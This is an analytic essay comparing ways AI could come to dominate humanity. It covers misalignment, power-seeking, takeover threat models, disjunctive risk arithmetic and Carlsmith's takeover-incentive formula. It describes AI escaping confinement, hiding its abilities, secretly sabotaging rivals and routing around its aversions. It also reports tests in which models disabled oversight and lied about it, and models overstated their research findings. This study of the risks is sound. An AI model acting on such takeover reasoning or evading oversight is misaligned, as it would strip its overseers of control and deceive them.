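# The paths by which AI systems could come to dominate humanity, compared

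## What would it mean for AI systems to dominate humanity?

Artificial intelligence (AI) would dominate humanity if AI systems, or a few people who command them, decided what becomes of humanity and the rest of humanity could no longer reverse this. The worry is about as old as the computer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research with contributions from more than 100 experts, notes that Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI now lists loss of control among four systemic risks that need assessment. Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Some think AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others think even human extinction is plausible.

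People who worry about AI domination describe several ways it could happen. Some expect a single system far more capable than any person to seize power, while others expect many ordinary systems to do so together. In other accounts, people gradually hand over decisions without anyone intending the result, or a small group gives the orders and the AI obeys. Each of these is a *path*, meaning a set of conditions and events that together would lead to domination. Comparing paths requires a few terms, most of which writers on the subject use in more than one way.

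### Agents, misalignment and power-seeking

An *agent* is a system that pursues goals by making plans and acting on them over many steps. A travel assistant would be a simple agent if it were told to get a family to Lisbon by Friday, booked the flights, detected on Thursday that the airline had cancelled one, and rebooked through Madrid. A calculator is not an agent, because it gives an answer and stops. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes how developers build agents around a language model. The user states an objective in ordinary words, the model draws up a plan, and the wider system carries out the plan and revises it as results come in. A system does not need to be conscious to be an agent in this sense, because the term refers only to what the system does.

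A system is *misaligned* when it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. The same thing happens with people. A call centre that pays staff for each call they close will soon have staff who hang up on difficult customers. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that was rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly dry tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. That reward was a poor measure of what the designers wanted, but a system can also learn the wrong goal from a good reward. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

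Misalignment comes in degrees, and mild misalignment is harmless. Thorstad imagines a system that puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Misalignment also depends on whose intentions the system is judged against. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) notes that a system that pursues its developer's objectives may refuse its users' instructions. A system perfectly aligned with a would-be dictator would be more dangerous to everyone else because of that alignment.

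*Power-seeking* means trying to gain or keep resources, influence or freedom from correction, usually as a means to some other goal. The term doesn't imply malice. A student who doesn't know what career she wants is seeking power in this sense when she saves money and picks the subjects that keep the most courses open to her. So is a department head who resists every review of his budget.

Domination differs from ordinary rule because it lasts and the ruled cannot undo it. A government that can lose the next election has power over its citizens, sometimes a great deal, but does not dominate them. Domination of humanity by AI systems could be comfortable. The nearest everyday case may be a well-kept dog, which eats well and sees a vet, but whose owner decides where it lives, whether it breeds and when it dies. The dog can influence small matters, such as the hour of its walk, but cannot change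 the arrangement.

### When AI's gain is humanity's loss

*Disempowerment* means that nearly all people lose effective influence over the large decisions that shape their future, whether or not they survive. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, argues that inferring disempowerment from the growing power of AI systems confuses two meanings of "power".

Power can mean power *over* others, the ability to get them to do what they would not otherwise do, or power *to* achieve things, the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions. When one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other party loses by definition. This does not apply to legitimate power, such as a basketball coach's power over the players, which the coach holds with their consent and for their good. But one party can gain power to achieve things while others gain it too. The standard prediction about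 AI concerns this second kind of power, since it holds that systems with goals may gather money, computers and technology because these help with almost any goal. Human loss does not follow from that prediction without further premises.

Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss. He uses "domination" to mean illegitimate power over people, which is narrower than the lasting state defined above. Incapacitation is the loss of the power to build a good daily life, with food, shelter, friends and meaningful work. Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence over the course of civilisation, and is the closest of the three to disempowerment as defined here.

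His example of a harmless gain in power is a researcher who cures cancer. The cure makes the researcher rich and gives patients longer, healthier lives. An AI agent could gain power in the same way. Suppose a hospital trust runs an agent that designs treatments, and each success brings in money for more computers and laboratories. After ten years the agent can do vastly more than at the start, but people have lost nothing. The agent compels nobody, patients can do more with their lives than before, and voters and the trust still decide what it works on and whether it runs at all.

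A small change to the case could make the agent's gain harm the city's residents, for example if the laboratories took electricity and land that the city needs. Whether the trust can switch the agent off matters even more. Bales draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that one party dominates another if it is *able* to control it illegitimately, even if it never does so. If the trust could no longer stop the agent, patients would depend on the agent's restraint, however good the treatments were.

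Bales then asks what would have to be true for AI's gain to become humanity's loss, and finds two routes. On the first, AI systems acquire power over people, either to use their labour or to stop them from shutting a system down or building a rival. This requires a middling level of ability, which Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone". A weak system could not overpower people, and a sufficiently strong one might have no use for their labour and no reason to fear them. The argument is also simplest if force works better than trade, but force often does not. People would retaliate with the help of whatever AI they still controlled. They might also side with some systems against others, unless one system had a *decisive strategic advantage*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to permit complete world domination.

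The second route is taking resources, and it does not require a Goldilocks zone. An AI system that takes land, energy and minerals can deprive people of the means of a decent life without giving anyone orders.

Both routes depend heavily on what Bales, following earlier writers, calls broadly scoped goals, which cover long periods and large scales. One example is making money without limit, by any method and forever. Under that goal, even slight human interference would count as a loss, whereas a system with the narrow goal of advising on one share trade within the next minute could succeed with modest means. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will have broadly scoped goals. He thinks the existing case for radical disempowerment is speculative, though relatively strong if one grants the assumptions of its best-known defenders.

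He mostly sets aside the combined effect of many systems, and this gap matters for several of the paths. He concedes in his notes that a large number of systems with narrow goals could strip people of resources, much as locusts strip a field. In that case, no single system would need a broad goal.

### Extinction, collapse and permanent disempowerment

Discussions of AI catastrophe often slide from one terrible outcome to another. Dung, in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, for example, offers an argument for "the permanent disempowerment of humanity, e.g. human extinction". Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist on keeping three outcomes apart:

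- Human extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A catastrophe that killed billions and left survivors would fall short of it.
- Irreversible civilisational collapse means that humanity has permanently lost the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation, though people may still be alive. Recovery would not have to bring back today's institutions.
- Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, together with every realistic way of regaining it. People could be numerous and prosperous throughout.

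The outcomes can overlap, and they need not occur in a particular order. Domination overlaps most with permanent disempowerment. A ruined world of scattered survivors with nobody in command would be a collapse without domination. An AI takeover could lead to extinction, and Bales gives a reason to think disenfranchisement would raise that risk. People who care whether humanity continues now make many large decisions, and disenfranchisement would remove that safeguard.

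An enormous harm caused by AI, such as a financial crash or a regional war, would not by itself establish extinction, irreversible collapse or disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the route from a harmful event to a permanent outcome into steps. The harm has to spread, efforts to stop it have to fail, and preservation or recovery has to fail as well. Each step needs its own evidence. An argument for extinction must explain why populations scattered across the globe would all die, including those less dependent on modern infrastructure. An argument for irreversible collapse must explain why survivors could never rebuild, not just why recovery would be slow. Extensive delegation is not enough to show disempowerment, because people constantly delegate while keeping the ability to change the rules or replace the system. The argument must show that they would lose this ability permanently.

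The authors put the point in terms of probability. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI brings about, E the event that at least one of the three permanent outcomes occurs, and Q the chance of avoiding all three given C. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe, P(C), is 10 per cent and the chance of avoiding the permanent outcomes afterwards, Q, is 95 per cent. Together they contribute half a percentage point to P(E). Evidence that doubles P(C) raises this contribution to one point, while evidence that Q is instead 50 per cent raises it to five. Demonstrations of dangerous behaviour mainly affect estimates of P(C) and barely change estimates of Q. The last term covers outcomes that arrive without a catastrophe, including a slow and orderly loss of influence, which an estimate based only on disasters would miss.

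### Active and passive loss of control

*Loss of control* is a state in which people can no longer steer or stop AI systems. It is *active* if the systems resist, as when an agent copies itself to outside servers before engineers can shut it down and hides that it has done so. It is *passive* if people have handed over too much to the systems to be able to intervene. For example, a grid operator might let AI balance the electricity supply and, because the system works well, stop training engineers to do the job by hand. After fifteen years, nobody could take over, even if the off switch still worked.

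Bengio and colleagues identify three requirements for active loss of control: AI systems must be able to undermine human control, have a propensity to do so, and be deployed where they have the opportunity. Passive loss of control requires no such propensity. Competition and well-earned trust could be enough to produce it, as decisions grow too complex or opaque for people to check. The two therefore call for different evidence. An experiment in which a model deceives its overseers is relevant to active loss of control but has little bearing on passive loss of control.

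Most definitions of loss of control concern control of the AI itself. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines control as people's ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this account, people can lose control without AI gaining it, because disruption alone can put their goals out of reach. The paper adds that such losses do not require superintelligence and have long been possible. Its definition is so broad that it includes many ordinary misfortunes, but it brings out a distinction that also matters for power, between losing control of AI systems and losing control of the future. Either could happen without the other. For example, if a junta ruled the world through obedient AI, nearly everyone would have lost control of the future even though the AI was still under human control.

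### Who would hold the power

Bales opens his paper with three ways AI might disempower humanity, which differ in who ends up in charge. In an *AI takeover*, AI systems seize power for their own goals. In *power concentration*, a few people use AI that obeys them to gain decisive power, for instance through a coup. In *gradual disempowerment*, people lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, without any coordinated seizure of power, and power might end up with nobody in particular. AI systems would then decide humanity's future through many separate decisions that no person or machine directs. Gradual disempowerment would count as domination only once people could no longer reverse it.

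Whether AI systems or the people using them hold power affects which remedies could work. Better alignment would make a takeover by AI systems less likely, but by itself it would do nothing to stop a small group whose systems do what it wants, and it might even help that group. Power could also shift from people to AI systems, since rulers who depend on AI to keep power could later lose control of the AI.

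### Why almost any goal makes power useful

The argument for expecting a takeover usually starts from *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some means are useful for a very wide range of ends. In a well-known example that Tarsney repeats, a robot cannot fetch coffee if it has been shut down. Staying in operation is as useful to that robot as to one that makes paperclips, and so are money, information and freedom from interference. A system could therefore have a reason to acquire power without valuing it for its own sake.

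Tarsney gives the idea a mathematical form. He supposes an agent that knows what it could bring about from each option and values an option by the expected worth of the best result available from it. If the agent could achieve everything from option B that it could from option A, and more, then the best result from B is at least as good as the best from A, whatever the agent's goals. For example, staying switched on is at least as good as being off now, if the agent can freely switch off later without penalty.

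Real options rarely nest so neatly. One might bring money and another allies, and which is better depends on the agent's goals. Tarsney proves that no convergent goal, including power, can rank all the options an agent might face, so in many situations the argument yields no prediction. It becomes more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because such power would let it bring about almost anything. The argument may therefore be of little help in predicting how an AI system will behave in an ordinary job, and more help in predicting what it will do on the rare occasion when it has such a chance.

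A capable system will not necessarily seek power, even where power is plainly useful. Thorstad observes that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The case for catastrophe also requires agents that would pursue power even to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and hence agents whose goals give human freedom very little weight. Thorstad finds that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems he examines establish that AI systems would be like this. As evidence that language models grasp human values better than the classic examples imply, he reports asking GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, which it refused to do, giving sensible moral reasons.

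That exchange is weak support, because a model can state a moral rule and still break it when a task conflicts with it. Thorstad himself notes that a system with bad goals would have reason to hide them. Bengio and colleagues report laboratory tests in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. The instruction strongly encouraged this behavior, so the tests do not show what models would do without such an instruction.

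Uuk and colleagues rated the quality of 19 such studies, which covered eight properties, including deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate. They judged the overall evidence for active loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade for the strength of the evidence rather than an estimate of probability. None of the studies generalised well to real-world use, and the models they tested date from mid-2025 or earlier.

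## Why think that many paths lead there?

AI would have to become very capable before it could bring about domination, whoever ended up in command. The case for many paths therefore often starts with the ways such AI could arise. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the best-known account. It describes five routes to a superintelligence, which it defines as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

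### Bostrom's five routes

One route is *machine AI*, in which programmers might borrow a few principles from the brain, write a modest program that improves its own design, or rerun something like evolution inside a computer. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online summary of the relevant pages, reports Bostrom's rough conclusion that a full rerun of evolution would require too much computing power to be practical for a century, though shortcuts might reduce the amount needed.

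*Whole brain emulation* would copy a particular person's brain. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom explains that technicians would freeze a brain, cut it into thin slices and scan the slices with microscopes. Software would trace the connections between neurons, and a very large computer would run the resulting model. This would take sophisticated equipment but no deep new theory. When Bostrom and Müller surveyed several groups about which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, 46 per cent of respondents from conferences on artificial general intelligence chose emulation, but none from a list of the most cited AI authors did.

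*SRG 4*, the next summary in the series, covers the three remaining routes, which all start from living people. *Biological enhancement* through better nutrition would bring modest gains, but repeated genetic selection of embryos might produce a population whose average member was cleverer than anyone who has ever lived. Bostrom thought *brain-computer links* unlikely to be enough, because implants carry health risks, it is hard to improve on the senses for getting information into the brain, and the brain would probably remain the bottleneck. *Networks and organisations* could become more intelligent as a whole through faster communication, better incentives and better ways of pooling what their members know.

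Bostrom infers from this list that superintelligence is more likely to arrive, since one path may work even if another fails. If brain scanning proves impossible, machine AI may still succeed. The inference is sound, but the list may overstate how many paths there are. One participant in the online discussion objected that organisations and enhanced people have limits, that only digital minds could go far beyond what exists now, and that the paths are not independent. Another replied that a team of people with steadily improving AI has no upper limit. The first answered that most of the team's intelligence would then come from the AI.

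Bostrom expected the routes to advance one another, so progress on a slower route can speed up the leading one. He thought emulation research would probably contribute to brain-inspired AI before anyone had a working emulation. Cleverer people would also make faster progress in computer science, so machines would overtake them sooner. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence*, a pair of diagrams of the book's argument, has arrows running from human enhancement and from networks into AI and emulation.

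By 2026 machine AI is far ahead, with language models trained to act as agents, alone or in teams. Herd (2025), in *Will LLM agents become the first takeover-capable AGIs?*, put the chance that general AI will arrive by this route at around 60 per cent. Herd's category is broad and includes any system whose core learned largely from human language, however much other software surrounds it. One reader asked what an alternative would look like, since a system trained mainly on video still has to follow instructions in words, and a well-known theorem-proving system had started from a language model. Another reader thought few people studied teams of interacting agents because no such teams existed yet, but less than two years later they are in ordinary use.

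Machine AI is so much more likely to succeed than the other four routes that they add little to the overall chance of reaching superintelligence. For example, if machine AI had a 90 per cent chance of success and each of the others had an independent 10 per cent chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 93 per cent.

The winning route also affects how well people understand the result. Bostrom hoped that developers would work from mathematical first principles, because this would force them to know what they were building. He thought it less desirable to rely on massive computing power instead of insight, since developers could then succeed without that knowledge. Language models are closer to this second approach, because developers train them on enormous amounts of text and then study what they have learned.

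### Many services instead of one agent

Very capable AI might not be an agent with far-reaching goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that general intelligence could consist of a large and growing collection of services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

Drexler's main example is translation. A superb translation system would benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, but its job would still be to turn one text into another and stop. It would have no use for money or for protection from being switched off. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any goal. People usually cite it to show that a brilliant system might have terrible goals, but Drexler infers from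 it that developers can apply superhuman ability to bounded tasks for which seeking power has no value.

Rapid self-improvement would not require an agent either. AI research consists of tasks such as proposing designs, running tests and checking results. If AI can speed up every human task, it can speed up these, and the improved tools will speed them up further. The improvement would happen across an industry of tools, while the products customers received stayed fixed and could be tested. Drexler concludes that an agent able to rewrite itself would add little, because a collection of AI services that could also develop new ones could already do whatever people wanted from such an agent.

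Commercial pressures favour this arrangement. Buyers want products that behave predictably, and a system tuned for one task wastes less computing power on other tasks. Drexler adds that services can compete with and criticise one another, and that asking people for advice will often be cheap and useful.

Other pressures favour agents. Many of the jobs people most want done, such as running a company or doing a week of programming, require a system that plans and follows through. Supervision costs money, so an owner who wants to get richer has a reason to prefer one agent with an open-ended instruction to a hundred services that each need directing. Competitors who keep human supervision may then lose to those who drop it. Herd expects general problem-solving to be so advantageous that progress towards it is inevitable.

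Events have favoured Herd on this point, since developers built general agents as soon as they could and customers bought them. But Drexler's model always included stable agents that perform particular tasks, and an agent that fixes a program and then stops fits it fairly well. Safety depends on how far an agent's goals reach, and Bales's argument likewise depends on agents having broadly scoped goals. Drexler also warns that AI services could empower bad actors and make it easier to build a dangerous agent. So even if his proposal succeeded completely, it would do little to stop a few people from using obedient AI to dominate everyone else.

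### The disjunctive argument

Capable AI is only the first step on a path to AI domination. In the most common story about AI risk, a research group builds a general AI, which improves itself until it is superintelligent, escapes from its creators, and takes over the world. Critics correctly reply that each added detail makes this particular story less likely, because all the details have to come true together.

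Sotala (2019), in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, argues that ruling out one path to catastrophe does not justify dismissing the risk. The worry has the form "A or B or C", where any one would be enough for disaster, so showing that A will not happen eliminates the risk from A but not from B or C.

In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, a summary of the chapter, Sotala builds the alternatives by varying the parts of the usual story. The AI's power might come from rapid self-improvement, from a few dangerous skills without general superintelligence, or from a gradual shift of work and decisions to machines. There might be one AI or many, and each might aim for complete control or something less.

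The paths differ most in how the AI gains its freedom. It could talk its way out of confinement or exploit a technical weakness. Its creators might also release it for profit, from criminal motives, because they believed confinement was wrong, or because they trusted it. They might also do so in desperation, for example if they were close to death and hoped that it could save them. Sotala adds a case that better confinement would not prevent, in which nobody releases the AI. It officially only advises a corporation, but its advice has never been wrong, and no manager will risk their job by going against it.

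Different combinations produce very different scenarios. In the scenario Sotala calls gradual takeover, companies, governments and individuals hand over functions to AI systems because they benefit from doing so, until the systems make all the decisions. In another, Google follows the advice of an AI strategic adviser and makes increasingly questionable choices. Code written by the adviser secretly sabotages rival AI projects, and Google becomes the dominant world power. Neither scenario depends on an AI escaping from a secure laboratory, so proving that such an escape is impossible would not rule them out.

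The number of scenarios is a poor guide to the size of the risk. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* identifies several dozen and concludes that no single solution will deal with them all. This is a fair point about remedies, but a longer list need not mean a higher probability. Splitting one scenario into two, according to whether it starts on a weekday or at the weekend, leaves the total chance unchanged, and adding impossible scenarios doesn't raise it either. A long list supports a high estimate only if at least some of the scenarios have a real chance of happening and are different enough that one can happen without the others.

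Critics can also answer the disjunctive argument by attacking an assumption that all or most of the stories share, rather than refuting the stories one by one. Evidence that people could always reverse a loss of control, for example, would count against every path to domination.

### What three small chances add up to

Suppose there are three routes to domination, each with a 10 per cent chance of happening. The chance that at least one happens depends on how the three are related.

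Suppose three routes each have a 10 per cent chance of happening. If they are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the chance of at least one is 27.1 per cent. If they always occur together, the chance of at least one is 10 per cent, the same as for a single route.

Adding the chances gives 30 per cent, but that would be right only if no two routes could happen in the same history, and usually they can. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, an earlier version of the argument, points out that an AI could gradually gain a great deal of power and later find a way to make itself far more powerful. That history would include two of the routes but only one loss of human control, so adding the chances would count it twice.

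If the routes share causes, the chance that at least one happens is between 10 and 27.1 per cent. Suppose each route requires powerful misaligned agents (condition M) and some further events of its own. The table keeps the chance of each route at 10 per cent and varies only how much of that chance depends on M.

| How the three routes are related | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| Independent | 27.1% |
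| M has a 50% chance; given M, each route independently has a 20% chance | 24.4% |
| M has a 20% chance; given M, each route independently has a 50% chance | 17.5% |
| They always occur together | 10% |

In the second row, M has a chance of one half, and the chance that at least one route happens given M is 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8 per cent, so the total is 24.4 per cent. The third row works the same way. The total gets closer to 10 per cent as the shared condition becomes less likely and the routes become more likely given that condition.

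Real routes share many causes. Nearly all of them become more likely if AI improves very quickly, if companies race one another, or if governments are slow to notice trouble, so the routes tend to succeed or fail together. But a small group that seized power with obedient AI might shut down every rival project, making a later takeover by some other AI less likely. If effects like this outweighed the shared causes, the total could rise above 27.1 per cent, though never above 30.

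The paths that share the fewest conditions with the others add most to the total probability. A misaligned system might seize power through hacking, persuasion or robots, but all three paths fail if alignment succeeds. A coup by people whose AI obeys them could still happen. Adding the coup to the list therefore raises the total more than adding a fourth, equally likely way for a misaligned system to seize power.

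Each route also requires a series of conditions to hold, so it can be unlikely even when each condition is more likely than not. A route with five conditions, each with a 63 per cent chance once the earlier ones hold, has about a 10 per cent chance overall (0.63⁵ ≈ 0.1). Engineers draw such structures as *fault trees*, with AND joining the conditions within a route and OR joining the routes.

Both features affect which safeguards are worth most. In the second row of the table, halving the chance of M halves the total, from 24.4 to 12.2 per cent. Blocking a single route is worth doing, but it leaves the other two open, so halving the remaining chance of just one route lowers the total only to 21.2 per cent.

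People who doubt the argument can use the same arithmetic. In an online discussion of *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, a critic complained that Sotala had left out many conditions that would have to hold. Another point in the discussion was that responses to AI are also disjunctive, since any one of several safeguards might succeed. If an attempted takeover had to get past three safeguards, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of stopping it, it would succeed one time in eight. But several safeguards can also fail for the same reason. A government that does not believe an AI is dangerous, for example, may not monitor it, restrict it or prepare to switch it off.

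### Many histories and many options

The phrase "many paths" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can mean that the future might go wrong in many ways, as in Sotala's argument. It can also mean that one AI has many ways of taking over and can choose among them. Such an AI needs only one of them, and seeing how easy a takeover would be may persuade it to try, just as an undecided burglar may break in once he finds four windows unlocked.

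*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024) shows how much the classic argument for AI takeover depends on the options available to a single AI. It lists the conditions that must hold for an AI to rationally attempt a takeover, starting with what the AI must be like. The AI must be able to make plans, and a plan must drive its behaviour in the case at hand. It must be coherent enough to carry the plan out, unlike a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and doesn't. It must also consider plans that involve taking over.

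Some of the AI's goals must also concern outcomes in the world, over a period long enough for it to take over and then use its power. Carlsmith regards the length of this period as a weak point in the classic arguments. People will want AI to pursue results over months or a year, but that does not mean the AI will care about the whole future of the universe.

Even an AI that meets all these conditions needs an incentive. It compares its favourite takeover plan with the best course of action that involves no takeover, which Carlsmith calls the "best benign alternative". The result depends on five things: how much the AI values that alternative, how much it values the world after a successful takeover, how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad a failed attempt would be for it. One simple way to put them together is that the AI attempts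 a takeover only if

p × (T − I) + (1 − p) × F > B.

Here p is the chance of success, T is the value to the AI of having taken over, and I is its dislike of the necessary steps. F is the value to the AI of a failed attempt, and B is the value of the benign alternative.

Suppose an AI already gets most of what it wants by cooperating, which it values at 90 (B), compared with 100 for a successful takeover (T) and 0 for a failed one (F). It has two takeover plans. The first has a 97 per cent chance of success but relies on lying, which training has made the AI dislike enough to lower the value of success to 85. That plan is worth 0.97 × 85, or about 82. The second avoids lying but has only an 80 per cent chance of success, so it is worth 80. Both are worth less than 90, so the AI keeps cooperating. If it then becomes more capable and finds a plan with a 95 per cent chance of success that involves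 nothing it dislikes, that plan is worth 95. The AI now has a reason to take over, although its goals and its dislike of lying haven't changed.

More options can therefore change the AI's decision as well as its chance of success. Writers on AI safety call one version of this problem the "nearest unblocked neighbor". Developers block one route, perhaps by giving the AI a strong aversion to killing people, and a very capable AI finds another route to much the same result that doesn't trigger the aversion. For example, it might design a successor that lacks the aversion and have it do the killing.

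The classic argument assumes that an AI could take over very easily, with almost certain success, and in many different ways. If so, hardly any of the other quantities matter. Even a slight preference for taking over would be enough, because failure is so unlikely and some route will avoid whatever the AI dislikes. Carlsmith illustrates this with Bostrom's AI that has to make at least one paperclip, and takes over the world to check repeatedly that it has done so. The example looks silly because it assumes that taking over the world has almost no downside. If the attempt carried even a 1 per cent risk that people would shut the AI down and destroy its paperclip, the extra checking would not seem worth the risk.

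Carlsmith also questions whether the power an AI gained would be worth having. A ruler might gladly accept a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but not want one they could win only by reducing it to a nuclear wasteland. An AI that needed help from AIs with different goals would also have to share what it gained.

If success is not easy, the AI's particular motives matter. With the same numbers as before and no dislike of the steps involved, the AI needs a better than 90 per cent chance of success. If failure is worse than getting nothing, say −100, it needs more than 95 per cent. But an AI that gets little from cooperation, with B at 10 and F at 0, would attempt a takeover at any chance above 10 per cent. How people treat and train an AI could therefore decide whether it makes an attempt. They can try to make cooperation worth more to it and to instil aversions to deception and harm. If there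 are only a few routes, and all involve hacking data centres or lying to people, even rough training against such behaviour might be enough.

In a reply to Carlsmith, Matthew Barnett, like Bales, doubts that force would work better than trade, even for an AI that did not share human values. Such an AI could sell its services and buy an enormous number of paperclips. Barnett expects any future war of conquest to have humans and AI systems on both sides. His argument covers only violent or unlawful takeovers, and he concedes that it does not cover people peacefully handing over control. Another participant gave an example of such a handover, in which AI systems persuade people to adopt a new ideology of submission to them.

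Another reply is that cooperation could not be made attractive enough to an AI whose values barely overlap with human ones. On this view, the AI would get almost nothing from the benign alternative, so B would be close to zero. The AI would also have a reason to choose plans that looked harmless but slowly shifted the situation in its favour. The disagreement largely depends on how well developers can shape an AI's motives, which Carlsmith treats as an open empirical question.

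A low chance of success would not always deter an AI, either. In a scenario Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", several AI systems each suspect that a rival is about to act. An AI that waits may lose everything to whichever moves first, so its benign alternative could be worth very little. With B at 2, a plan with a 5 per cent chance of success would be worth attempting. Most of the attempts in this scenario would fail, and people would eventually contain the systems, but only after catastrophic damage.

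## Would it take one superintelligence, or would many ordinary systems do?

Carlsmith's conditions describe when an AI would try to take over, but not how it would become powerful enough to succeed. In the older account, one system becomes so much more capable than everyone else that nobody can stop it. In another, AI systems no cleverer than a capable person could succeed because there would be hundreds of millions of them.

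### One system far ahead

*The Problem*, published in 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a single system could come to dominate humanity. MIRI has spent two decades studying how to align superintelligence. Its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond soon and aggressively.

The argument begins with the claim that AI progress will not stop at human level. Within a year, AI in the board game Go went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. AlphaGo Zero, which started with no knowledge of strategy and no human games to learn from, surpassed every human player in three days. MIRI sees physical reasons to expect AI to pass human level in other areas too. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and connecting more chips can give an AI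 ten times more computing power. Evolution could not enlarge the human brain so easily, because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal.

Go is a favourable case, though. Its rules are fixed and known, so a program can practise against itself millions of times without interacting with the outside world. Most of science and politics can't be practised this way.

The next step is self-improvement. Because an AI is software, engineers can redesign it quickly, and a capable enough AI could redesign itself. The improved version would be better at AI research and could make the next improvement sooner. I. J. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

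Whether such a loop explodes depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose every doubling of an AI's ability also doubles the speed of AI research, and the first doubling takes a year. If each doubling needs the same amount of research as the last, the second takes six months, the third takes three, and all the rest fit inside the second year. If each needs twice as much research as the one before, every doubling takes a year. If each needs three times as much, the second takes eighteen months and the third twenty-seven, so the loop slows down even though AI is still improving AI. Grace (2022) notes in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that technology already helps to improve technology, and that a confident prediction of doom needs evidence that this particular loop is fast.

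The speed of the loop also determines whether one system can leave the others behind. If ability doubles once a year, a project with a three-month lead is about 19 per cent ahead. If ability doubles once a week, the same lead amounts to thirteen doublings, which puts the project ahead by a factor of about 8,000. With a slow loop, a project would need a very long head start to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

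MIRI then imagines that a superintelligence with such a lead could do at least as much as a small nation of brilliant scientists working round the clock at 10,000 times human speed. They would get through about two hundred years of scientific work every week. MIRI concedes that experiments would slow them down, since thinking faster does not make a physical test run faster. But these scientists could work as the designers of space probes do, with careful planning, simulations and few physical tests. They could also favour tiny machines or engineered microorganisms, which can run experiments and build things much faster than large equipment.

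MIRI argues that the system's technology would soon give it a decisive strategic advantage, like that of a modern army over an eleventh-century one. Until then, it would hide its abilities or make itself indispensable. It could prepare several takeover attempts at once and would need only one to succeed.

MIRI also rejects Barnett's expectation that such a system would prefer trade to force. Under economists' law of comparative advantage, even a party that is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker one. But that assumes the stronger party can't gain more by replacing the weaker one, as people did when they replaced horses with cars.

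The figure of 10,000 is open to doubt. MIRI supports it by citing the speed of transistors, but a single thought may take an enormous number of transistor switches, so an AI's speed of thought depends on how much computing power it has. Hardware that can run 10,000 copies of a system at human speed could run, at best, one copy at 10,000 times human speed, so running copies faster means running fewer of them.

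### How much AI research does AI already do?

AI has begun to improve AI. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, estimates that the company's Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models. The estimate does not measure how much faster the work goes.

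A simple calculation shows why the difference matters. If the 26 per cent is a share of working time, Claude's part now takes no time, and people do the rest at their old pace, research would go 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. With a 90 per cent share, it would go ten times as fast. The tasks that AI takes over last therefore speed up research the most. The calculation leaves out some benefits, since AI can also help people with their share and run experiments that nobody would have had time for.

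Inventing new methods may be one of those last tasks. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique. Epoch compared the improvement with that from a recent human technique the models had never seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. The models overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the human technique, did better but did not fully solve the task.

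These percentages measure invention on one problem, and by a demanding standard. The human technique was a published success, and most human attempts at something comparable would presumably fall short of it too. Still, Prime Intellect, an AI company, saw a similar result when it had several models do research without internet access. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the ingredients that worked best all resembled ones already in the literature.

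Models do much better at research tasks that call for less originality. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had largely solved the test fifteen months later. So Claude could lead a quarter of the work at an AI company while people still supplied most of the new ideas.

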